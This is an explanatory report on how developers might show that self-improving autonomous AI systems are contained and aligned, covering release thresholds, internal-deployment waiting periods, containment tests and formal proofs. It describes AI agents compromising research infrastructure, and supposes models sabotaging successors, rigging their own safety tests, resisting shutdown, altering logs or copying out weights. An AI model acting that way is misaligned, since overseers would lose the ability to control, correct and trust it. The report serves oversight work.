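# Criteria for demonstrating containment and alignment before releasing self-improving autonomous AI systems

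## What is being asked for, and of which systems

AI developers normally test what a new system can do and how it behaves before they release it, whether to selected partners, to the public as a service, or as files that anyone can download. Some developers and critics say that nobody should release a system that can improve itself, choose its own goals or work without supervision until its developer has also shown that outside limits on it will hold (containment) and that its own aims are sound (alignment).

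In late 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and co-founded DeepMind, told Bloomberg (2025) that he expected AI systems to be able to set their own goals, improve their own code and act autonomously within five or perhaps ten years. When asked whether Microsoft would hold back a superintelligent product until it was confident of controlling it, he agreed and called containment and alignment "necessary prerequisites — red lines". Later that month he told BBC radio that a system with all three capabilities looked like one people could not control (Shehadi, *British-Syrian AI boss Mustafa Suleyman calls for a 'humanist' AI*).

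It is unclear which systems this covers. Bloomberg asked Suleyman about superintelligence, which he defined as a system that can learn any new task and outperform all humans combined at every task. No system meets that definition, so on a strict reading the red lines don't apply to anyone yet. But a month earlier, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft AI Chief warns Superintelligence may become too powerful* (2025), he had defined superintelligence by self-improvement, independent goal-setting and autonomy. That definition makes the demand far more usable, because a system can have some of each long before it outperforms humanity at every task.

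### The three capabilities, by degrees

In 2023 Suleyman described recursive self-improvement, in Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), as an AI's power to modify and optimize its own code, with no human in the loop. The picture of a program editing itself fits today's systems only loosely. A language model's abilities sit mostly in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and a model at work does not normally rewrite those. What it can do is help to build its successor, the next version. The degree of self-improvement then depends on how much of that work the system does and on who decides what goes into the successor:

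1. The model writes code for its developers. A researcher asks for a script that removes duplicates from the training data, reads it and runs it.
2. The model carries out a whole research task that a person has defined. OpenAI's term for this is an "automated research intern", and in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, the company reported that it had one, able to do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.
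3. The model thinks up changes and tests them. It might try forty ways of ordering the training data and recommend one, and a person decides whether the successor gets it.
4. The model designs, tests and adopts changes to its successor unaided. When each version does this for the next, the self-improvement is recursive.

The step from the third degree to the fourth depends mainly on whether a person still decides, not on how much work the system does. OpenAI uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to divide AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. A system could do nearly all the labour in the last five and stay at the third degree, as long as a person still decides. But if the system sends its supervisor three hundred recommendations a day and the supervisor approves them all, the human decision is mostly a formality.

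Autonomy means carrying out long tasks without a person approving the steps. The shopping agent that Suleyman described to Bloomberg has little autonomy, because it clicks through web pages for a user but asks permission before each action. A coding agent that takes an assignment in the evening and hands over finished work in the morning has much more, because a person judges the result but never sees most of the steps. "Complete autonomy" would be something like a system that runs for months, pays for its own computing power and is accountable to no one.

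Goal-setting is harder to grade because every agent makes choices. An agent told to fix a bug may decide to write a test first, which is only a choice of means. An agent with a broad brief, such as making a model cheaper to run, has to choose which problems deserve a week of work. The vaguer the brief and the longer the task, the more the choice of means becomes a choice of ends. In the extreme case, a system pursues aims that nobody gave it, such as when it finishes its assignment and then starts collecting passwords for a project of its own.

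A system can have one of these capabilities without the others. A driverless taxi works all day without anyone approving its turns, but the passenger picks the destination and the taxi plays no part in developing its next software version. A search program that tunes a successor against a fixed score, with an engineer approving each change, contributes to self-improvement but sets no goals. A model that draws up its own research programme, with a person approving every experiment, sets goals but has hardly any autonomy. Each capability removes a point at which a person might have caught an error, so the combination worries people more than any single one. With all three, a bad goal could pass to the successor and then to later versions before anyone checked.

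### Containment and alignment

Containment means limiting, from outside the system, what it can reach, change, copy or spread to. Examples include a firewall between a model and the internet, and a lock on the weights that takes two employees to open. Alignment means that the system's own aims and dispositions lead it to act as intended and to accept human correction. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, describes containing a system as securing and controlling it, and aligning it as making it "care" enough about humans not to harm them. His description of alignment leaves out accepting correction, which matters because a system could care a great deal about people and still resist being switched off if it had concluded that it knew better.

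A system can be aligned without being contained. Suppose a hospital group gives a well-meaning agent full rights over its patient records and asks it to clear up duplicates. The agent would stop at once if anyone objected. Overnight, while nobody is watching, it merges the files of several thousand patients who share a name and birth date with another patient. The agent's aims are good, but the hospital has no cap on changes per hour and no backup that the agent can't overwrite, so a sincere mistake can affect the whole database.

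Suppose instead that a system would sabotage its operators if it could, but it runs on a machine with no network connection and can output only mathematical proofs, which a separate program checks line by line before a person sees them. While this containment holds, the operators get correct proofs and the system does very little harm, though it is still hostile. Its clean record is almost no evidence of alignment, because a hostile system with no chance to do harm would produce the same record as a friendly one.

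Containment also has to protect the system from outsiders. Shehadi reported that Suleyman, speaking on the BBC, asked that developers be able to stop a system's uncontrolled spread and that outsiders be unable to hack or leak it. Even if a model is perfectly aligned, a thief who copies its weights can retrain them for other purposes.

### Whether containment has to come first

"Containment has to come first—or alignment is the equivalent of asking nicely," Suleyman wrote on X, in a post quoted by the news story *Microsoft AI CEO: We're building superintelligence backwards*. The case for this order is that researchers can easily misjudge a system's aims, and a limit that works whatever those aims are protects against that mistake. Containment also gives researchers the safe place they need to find out what the aims are.

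The main objection is that a useful system cannot be fully enclosed. The proof-writing machine is safe because its output is so narrow, but most customers want an agent that reads their mail, runs code on their servers and spends their money. Each of these permissions creates a gap in the enclosure. Self-improvement makes the problem harder, because its purpose is for something the system produced to leave the enclosure and become part of the next system. Suleyman has been open about the difficulty. The headline of his 2023 interview with Marketplace described containing AI as both imperative and nearly impossible.

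OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 offers evidence for both sides. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with heavy restrictions. According to OpenAI, computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. In August it moved a model called Astra into more secure environments because of early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. Over the next week, the chips allotted to Astra-class work in the workloads it analysed fell by a further 59.2 percent. Chips allotted to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the loss.

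The July discovery supports Suleyman's side, because agents did damage that stronger containment might have prevented and good intentions evidently did not. The other side can point out that the restrictions were burdensome enough for researchers to shift much of their computing to less restricted models, and a developer under competitive pressure will feel that burden every week.

Much of the dispute seems to come from treating one order of containment and alignment as right for every stage. There is a strong case for putting containment first in the laboratory, while nobody knows what a new system is like. After release, each customer's permissions loosen that containment, and publishing the weights removes the developer's own limits altogether. Safety then depends mostly on alignment and whatever precautions users take. So containment comes first in time, but a developer that wants to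 release a system with broad access cannot offer it as a substitute for evidence of alignment.

### Where systems stand in late 2026

In December 2025 Suleyman told Bloomberg that he saw no indication of systems improving themselves or operating autonomously. That judgement dated quickly.

The usual measure of autonomy is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a logistic curve to each AI agent's successes and failures. In a simple form, the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The agent may finish such a task much faster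 than the human expert.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, adding tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. METR's original plot had shown the time horizon of leading models, meaning the length of task they could complete, doubling every four months. The update found some abilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of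 2.3 either way. The true value behind a published horizon of 24 hours might therefore be anywhere from about 10 to 55 hours.

A 50 percent success rate is also a low bar for reliable work. If β were 1, a model with a 24-hour horizon at 50 percent success would have a horizon of only 6 hours at 80 percent. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is much wider for real work. At 80 percent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. This is a serious objection to forecasts that use the chart to measure what an agent can do in an office. It is less reassuring about safety, because an agent that can copy itself out of its enclosure on half its attempts is not contained.

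Figures from inside the companies bear more directly on self-improvement. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers. At OpenAI the research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, according to OpenAI. The company followed up in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Its estimates, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), show how fast the share of research tasks done without human help has grown:

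| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied widely by task. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but at 25 percent of those in writing the code that serves models to users. Their judgment also lags. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America, though the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. People still set the research priorities at OpenAI, where high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

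Current systems are therefore clearly at the second degree of self-improvement, with some work at the third. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), concluded that capabilities at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times). It also concluded that AI's contribution probably explained most of the speed-up. Progress can therefore accelerate a great deal while people still make the decisions. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

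### Four questions inside the demand

The condition "Show that it is contained and aligned before you release it" contains at least four questions, and Suleyman has answered some of them differently on different occasions. Whether Microsoft's pledge is specific enough to bind the company is a separate question.

A developer may have to show that a system cannot reach the internet, that nobody can steal its weights, or that it has particular aims. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may be useless for another.

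Suleyman has not been consistent about how strongly a developer must show that a system is contained and aligned. In his Bloomberg interview he accepted a question that used the word "confident", but elsewhere in the interview he said "prove", and on the BBC he said "provably". Confidence can be given as a percentage, with a known chance of error, whereas a strict proof allows no error within its assumptions. Nobody has such a proof for the aims of a large neural network.

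Suleyman asks in his essay who assesses whether containment and alignment have been demonstrated, but he doesn't answer. Anthropic's case shows why the question needs an answer. The company let METR see sensitive internal data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so METR's researchers and the public are in very different positions to judge the same conclusion.

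Criteria could apply before a system is built, while it is being developed, or before it is released. Suleyman's red lines concerned release, but he also told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not "continue to develop" a system that might run away from people. A year later, *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (The News International, 2026) gave a stricter rule, that developers should not build what they cannot align. Nobody can test the alignment of a system that does not exist yet, so a bar on building has to rest on forecasts and on evidence from earlier models. A bar on release allows direct tests but may come too late. The agents that compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure did so inside the company, where a release rule would not apply.

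## When the evidence is due

Two choices determine when a developer has to produce its evidence. The first is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger evidence or safeguards become due. The second is which decision has to wait for that evidence, such as starting a training run, using a model inside the company or selling it. A developer can set a fairly low threshold but let every decision go ahead anyway, or promise a complete halt at a threshold so high that the promise may not matter for years. Anthropic's policy is close to the first, and OpenAI's is close to the second.

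### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, contains two alternative tests for automated AI research. Models meet the first if they could do the work of all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

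- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at double the baseline rate. The new rate has to be double both what the company would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest pace it sustained, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much.
- It is plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or chips.
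- If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of AI progress means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a baseline year brings three times as much computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency (the same result from less computing), for 3 × 3 = 9-fold growth. Because these gains multiply, two such years in one bring 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth, a much stronger condition than doubling 9-fold growth to 18-fold.

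If the supply of chips still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to provide the remaining factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a similar figure, 2.5 to 3 times the old pace, and asks how much extra research labour that would take. Finding new algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that the speed-up would take four to nine times the labour at the start, and perhaps ten times by now, because the easy discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

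On these assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress by only about 20 percent, far short of the threshold. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated that, if the code was as good as before, coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. Even such a large change in how people work could accompany a modest change in how fast the models improve.

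### Whether Anthropic has crossed it

METR's published evidence that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace comes mainly from an index that Anthropic computes from benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. They found that scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

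Anthropic said it redacted most of the key evidence because the evidence could help other developers go faster. Cotra points out that the missing material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration, and Mowshowitz points out that it includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks. These address the second and third parts of Anthropic's test. An outsider can roughly check whether progress has doubled, but has to take METR's word on why it did and whether it will continue. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the answer was not obvious even with full access.

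The dispute over the exact speed-up from AI began with Anthropic's August risk report, its published assessment of the dangers its models pose, which put the figure at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low but called a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

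In early November Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published findings that Anthropic already had. On November 10 Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on its observations of current ones.

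Expected progress seems the right basis for the threshold, although it is harder to check. A company that declares the threshold crossed only after a full year of doubled progress will already have made two years' worth. Arguing over whether 1.97 is less than 2 also makes little sense when the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If the threshold is meant to give warning, a developer whose best estimate is close to it should treat it as crossed unless the developer can show otherwise.

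If a model crosses the line, Anthropic's commitments require it to seek a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers the model, but do not require it to stop any work. The company also plans to log all critical AI development work, carry out systematic alignment assessments and pursue ambitious security projects. It recommends much more for the industry, including a strong argument that the models have not acquired dangerous goals, but does not promise to meet that standard alone.

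### A hard case for the thresholds

Suppose a developer's models supply four fifths of its research labour while people still choose the projects. The company then has five times the research labour of its human staff alone. On Cotra's simple assumptions, algorithms would improve about 2.2 times as fast as before, and capabilities overall about 1.6 times as fast. Would this developer have to give anyone more evidence?

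Under Anthropic's second test, the developer does not yet owe the evidence unless it expects to reach double soon. It would reach double when the models' share of the labour rose from 80 percent to about 89 percent, even if people were still choosing every project. The first test is harder to apply because it depends on what the models could do. If people choose the projects only because company rules require it, and the models would choose just as well, the developer has already reached the threshold.

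Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, High, when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The developer in the example is well past High, but in this category High requires only stronger security controls. Critical means fully automated AI research, shown either by a superhuman research-scientist agent or by a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

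Five times the 2024 pace is a very high threshold. In Anthropic's example, it would mean 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, growth in a year. On the same rough model of research, reaching it would take 81 times the human staff's labour, leaving people to do little more than 1 percent of the work. The superhuman-agent test might trigger the halt sooner, but a developer could argue that its agents are not superhuman scientists as long as people are better at choosing projects. A company could therefore hand over nearly all of its research to AI and still be required only to improve its security.

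The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, focuses on how development work is set up. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The developer in the example falls short of true recursive self-improvement because people still make the choices. Treating everything short of it as routine would exempt that developer completely, so the intermediate configurations matter most. There is little agreement about them. The team behind the institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what kind.

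Anthropic's February risk report argued that the risk from automated research was very low. In its May review, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Part of the argument relied on a small staff survey, and Anthropic's summary of the survey counted one missing answer as a negative. METR also objected that the argument missed the middle ground, in which research could accelerate substantially before full automation.

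A threshold based on the pace of progress handles the hard case best, since it doesn't depend on who formally chooses the projects. But a change in pace shows up late, and only the developer has the data to measure it. A lower, earlier threshold based on the share of research labour that models supply would help, and Anthropic's policy acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

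### Which decision should wait

Once a model crosses the threshold, some decision about it has to wait for the evidence. Better evidence is available for each later decision in the model's life, but from internal deployment onwards, a mistake at each later stage also affects more people.

| Decision | Evidence a developer can have by then | What a mistake exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Forecasts and tests of earlier models | The developer's machines, and weights that someone may steal |
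| Internal deployment | Tests of the model itself | The company's code and research, and the successor |
| Limited release | Also a record of internal use | Selected partners and their systems |
| Public release | Also partners' experience | Anyone the model can affect, until the developer withdraws it |
| Release of weights | Also a record of public use | Everyone, with no way to recall the copies |

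Public release is too late for the main test of a self-improving system, because the system does its most consequential work before then, when it helps design its successor. Release is a sensible point for the main test of most other products. As AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* points out, a faulty brake line is of little concern to the public until the car is on the road.

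Suppose a developer finishes a model in March and plans to release it in June. From the first week, the model filters training data for its successor, rewrites the training code and drafts some of the safety tests. If the model has learned a harmful goal, the tests in June may catch it, but by then the model will have spent three months helping to build its successor. The tests could also be compromised if the model helped write them. Anthropic says in its policy that it expects the near-term risk of sabotage to be greatest from systems used heavily inside AI companies, which could influence both the training of their successors and the evidence of their own safety.

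Internal users can also misuse an unreleased model, and thieves can steal its weights. For reasons like these, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) called for earlier testing, forecasts of capabilities before training, and more security throughout development. The main model in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, for instance, was never meant for release.

A strict release rule on its own may make matters worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back public release unless development and internal deployment slow down too. One example it gives is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then kept from the public for more than four months. During such a delay, the developer's own researchers can keep using the better model, while outsiders lose sight of what it can do. This loss already affects what outsiders can conclude from the data on acceleration.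 As Mowshowitz notes, someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. That argument is untenable once the unreleased models are included.

An earlier gate has drawbacks. Internal use is one of the best sources of evidence about how a model behaves, and a developer that forbids it has to rely on artificial tests. Researchers also lose a tool that may help with both safety and capabilities work. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier.

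The case for blocking the training run is the weakest, because acting on such early evidence would stop harmless projects along with dangerous ones. A developer could instead deploy a new model internally in stages, first in a closed test environment, then for safety research, and only later to work on its successor. The main evidence should be due before that last stage, because a later check could come after the model has already helped build its successor. Further evidence would still be due before release, which brings new users and new ways to misuse the model.

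Anthropic's policy requires less than this. It covers internal models, including any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But once Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish its analysis and can use the model in the meantime. If the pace of progress doubles, those 30 days will bring as much progress as 60 days did before.

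### Waiting periods before internal use

Proposals for a gate at internal deployment appeared in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included speed limits on self-improvement among five principles for legislation. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Under his proposal, as quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), developers would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen this period substantially, and the government could block internal training or deployment that posed an unacceptable risk.

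Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It applies to each new model that advances the frontier, but covers only research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models, so the company's engineers could presumably use the model to write product code from the first day.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a wider ban that would be easier to police:

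1. The developer saves a checkpoint, the state of the model at one point in its training, and sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights.
2. For a set number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing.
3. Training of the same model continues in the meantime. If the wait blocked training too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.
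4. In an emergency the auditor may release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

The rule applies to a model family as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. If each checkpoint were compared only with the previous one, a developer could greatly increase capability through a series of steps, each too small to trigger the rule.

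Current practice offers a rough guide to how long the wait should be. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most serious risks. METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in 2025 and spent three of them on active testing. Anthropic's 14 days contain 10 business days, half the European minimum, whereas a 60-day wait contains about 43. annawang also expects some problems in more capable models to take longer to surface, such as those involving memory, long tasks or swarms of agents. Two weeks is too short to observe how an agent behaves over a month-long project.

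Critics have mostly objected that the waits would hardly slow AI down. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the best model already cleared for use, which is only slightly behind. Amodei had earlier hoped that slowing down could provide an extra year or two. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Anthropic's other step, delaying a pretraining run by six weeks, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both analyses rely on models from the same group, so their broad agreement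 is not independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses the wide uncertainty.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He assumes that a runaway process would take six more generations of Claude models, so the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

These are strong objections to using waiting periods to delay superintelligence by years. They matter less if the aim is to have test results on each model before it works on the next, because a wait can achieve that with little delay. But a fixed wait does not require the results to be good. On day 15, or day 61, the developer may put the model to work whatever the tests have found, unless a regulator steps in. A separate rule has to set out what happens when the results are bad.

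Another option is to bar developers from using a model for AI research until they have released it to the public. Outsiders could then examine the model before it helped build a successor, and the evidence required for release would protect internal use as well. But the rule would give developers an incentive to release models too early. Anthropic would have had to either keep Mythos out of its research for months or release a model it was deliberately holding back. A minimum age for models would avoid that pressure because it wouldn't depend on release. The AI Futures Project, quoted by annawang, has suggested allowing only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. At the pace METR measured, those models would be about a year and a half of ordinary progress behind the newest ones, and few developers would accept that unless their competitors had to do the same.

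## Showing that a system is contained

A developer that holds back a new model for 14 or 60 days has to know what to test in that time. The claim that a system is contained is too general to test directly, so it rests on narrower tests, such as whether an agent can get onto the internet, whether it can edit its own logs, and how long engineers need to shut down every running copy.

### The parts of the claim

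The most familiar part of containment is limiting which websites, other computers, other agents and people a system can reach. The evidence for this is a map of every route out of the enclosure, plus the results of tests in which skilled attackers look for routes missing from the map. Direct routes are easy to list, but indirect ones are harder because a machine with no outside connection may share equipment with a machine that has one.

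A developer also has to establish what the system can change. An agent with no internet access could still delete a researcher's experiment, give itself more permissions or alter its own containment settings. Listing the agent's permissions helps, as does testing whether it can exceed them. The developer also needs to test separately whether the agent can alter the logs, because investigators rely on them to find out what else it did.

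Preventing copying mostly means protecting the weights, which are very large files. The system might send them out itself, or a thief might take them. The developer needs a current list of every place that holds a copy, a record of who can open each one and, ideally, a limit on how much data can leave. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the machines that hold them can send out only 10 gigabytes a day. Copying them out would take about 100 days, which gives staff a good chance of noticing if they monitor the traffic.

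Finally, staff have to be able to stop the system and undo what it did. The best evidence is an unannounced drill on a normal working day, in which staff shut the system down, time how long it takes, and then search for copies that are still running. Undoing the effects depends on having backups that the system can't alter and on finding every account, password and file it left behind. Some effects, such as sent emails, can't be undone.

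How much of this a developer can show depends on where the system runs:

| Part of the claim | Test environment | Hosted service | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can reach | The developer controls every route | The developer controls its own servers, and customers add connections | Whoever runs the model decides |
| What it can change | Test machines only, if the walls hold | Whatever each customer permits | Whatever each user permits |
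| Whether it can get copied | The developer guards the weights | The developer guards the weights while serving many strangers | Anyone can copy it |
| Whether staff can stop it and undo the effects | The developer can halt the run and wipe the machines | The developer can withdraw the model, but not repair customers' systems | Nobody can recall every copy |

Containment during testing can be harder than expected because evaluators often switch off a model's usual safeguards to measure its full abilities. The test environment then has to contain a system that behaves worse than any version customers get. If a bank lets a hosted agent make payments, the developer can cut the agent off within minutes but can't get the money back. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer rely on containment and has to argue that the model lacks the capability to do serious harm, even after someone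 retrains it.

### The argument that containment is impossible

Some computer scientists think that no amount of testing could be enough, because perfect containment is mathematically impossible. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, made the best-known argument of this kind, which a journal published in 2021. It builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. The argument goes like this:

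1. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can take any program T and any input I and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether T will finish on I.
2. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that someone has a perfect harm checker. It takes any program and any input and always determines correctly whether running them will harm people.
3. Write a new program in two stages. It runs T on I in isolation, where T can't affect anything. If T finishes, the new program then does something that harms people.
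4. The new program harms people if and only if T finishes on I.
5. Run the harm checker on the new program. A verdict of "harmful" means that T finishes, and a verdict of "harmless" means that it runs forever. The checker has now solved the halting problem, which is impossible, so no perfect harm checker can exist.

For example, T might search for a counterexample to some mathematical conjecture and stop when it finds one. To decide whether the new program is dangerous, the checker would have to settle the conjecture. Asking a narrower question, such as whether a program will ever leave its enclosure, doesn't help, because Rice's theorem extends the result to every question about a program's behaviour whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

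Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from harm to containment by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program, with the state of the world as input. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise.

The words "allows it to act otherwise" limit what the theorem rules out, which is a filter that stops everything harmful, lets through everything harmless and works for every possible program. It doesn't rule out a cautious filter that blocks whatever it can't classify, or a machine with its network cable cut, which doesn't have to classify anything. The paper's objection to total isolation, that it gives up the system's benefits, is practical rather than mathematical.

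Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the theorem but point out that it concerns arbitrary programs. Engineers can instead start with a few components they have proved safe, combine them only in ways they have proved to preserve safety, and so build any number of larger systems with the same guarantee.

A single pass through an ordinary neural network, for instance, always finishes because it is a fixed number of arithmetic operations. If the input is L bits long, a checker could in principle solve the problem by trying all 2^L possible inputs. This is infeasible in practice, since a prompt of a hundred characters at eight bits each allows 2^800 possibilities, a number with 241 digits. Melo and colleagues suggest a design that needs less computation, in which a separate judge program inspects each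 output and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless default. The guarantee holds for any network used with the judge.

Writing the judge is the hard part. The isolated machine that outputs only mathematical proofs already has a reliable judge, its proof checker, but nobody knows how to write a judge that determines whether an email to a supplier will hurt anybody.

Turing's theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory. The finite memory of real computers does little to make containment easier to prove. Melo and colleagues note that checking every state of a finite computer would take a far larger computer, and checking that one would take a larger one still.

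Alfonseca and colleagues allow that formal proof works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but consider it useless for a superintelligence, which has to deal with the whole world. That seems right, but the enclosure around a superintelligence can itself be a restricted program. A proof that two trains can never enter the same stretch of track doesn't depend on the passengers' plans. Similarly, a firewall has a narrow job and a limited range of inputs, so engineers may be able to prove things about it without understanding the system behind it.

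### What machine-checked proofs now cover

Proofs about real software used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the shared components from which programmers build other software, in a collaboration with Theorem, a company that specializes in such proofs. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes.

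A Russian-language news item, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), explains that the researchers automatically turned each existing fuzz test into a formal specification, a precise statement of what the program must never do. Claude then wrote a proof, in a form that the proof checker Rocq can verify, that the program meets the specification on every input up to 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzz test can only sample them, but a proof covers them all by reasoning about the code.

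The proof took about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points (the places where a test hands its input to the library) and establish that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. They assume a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor. Most real deployments use x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week after Anthropic's announcement, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering a whole x86 program running under Linux. Zellic, a security firm, believes it is the first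 to publish one. Because such proofs concern the finished machine code, they hold even if the compiler that produced the code has bugs.

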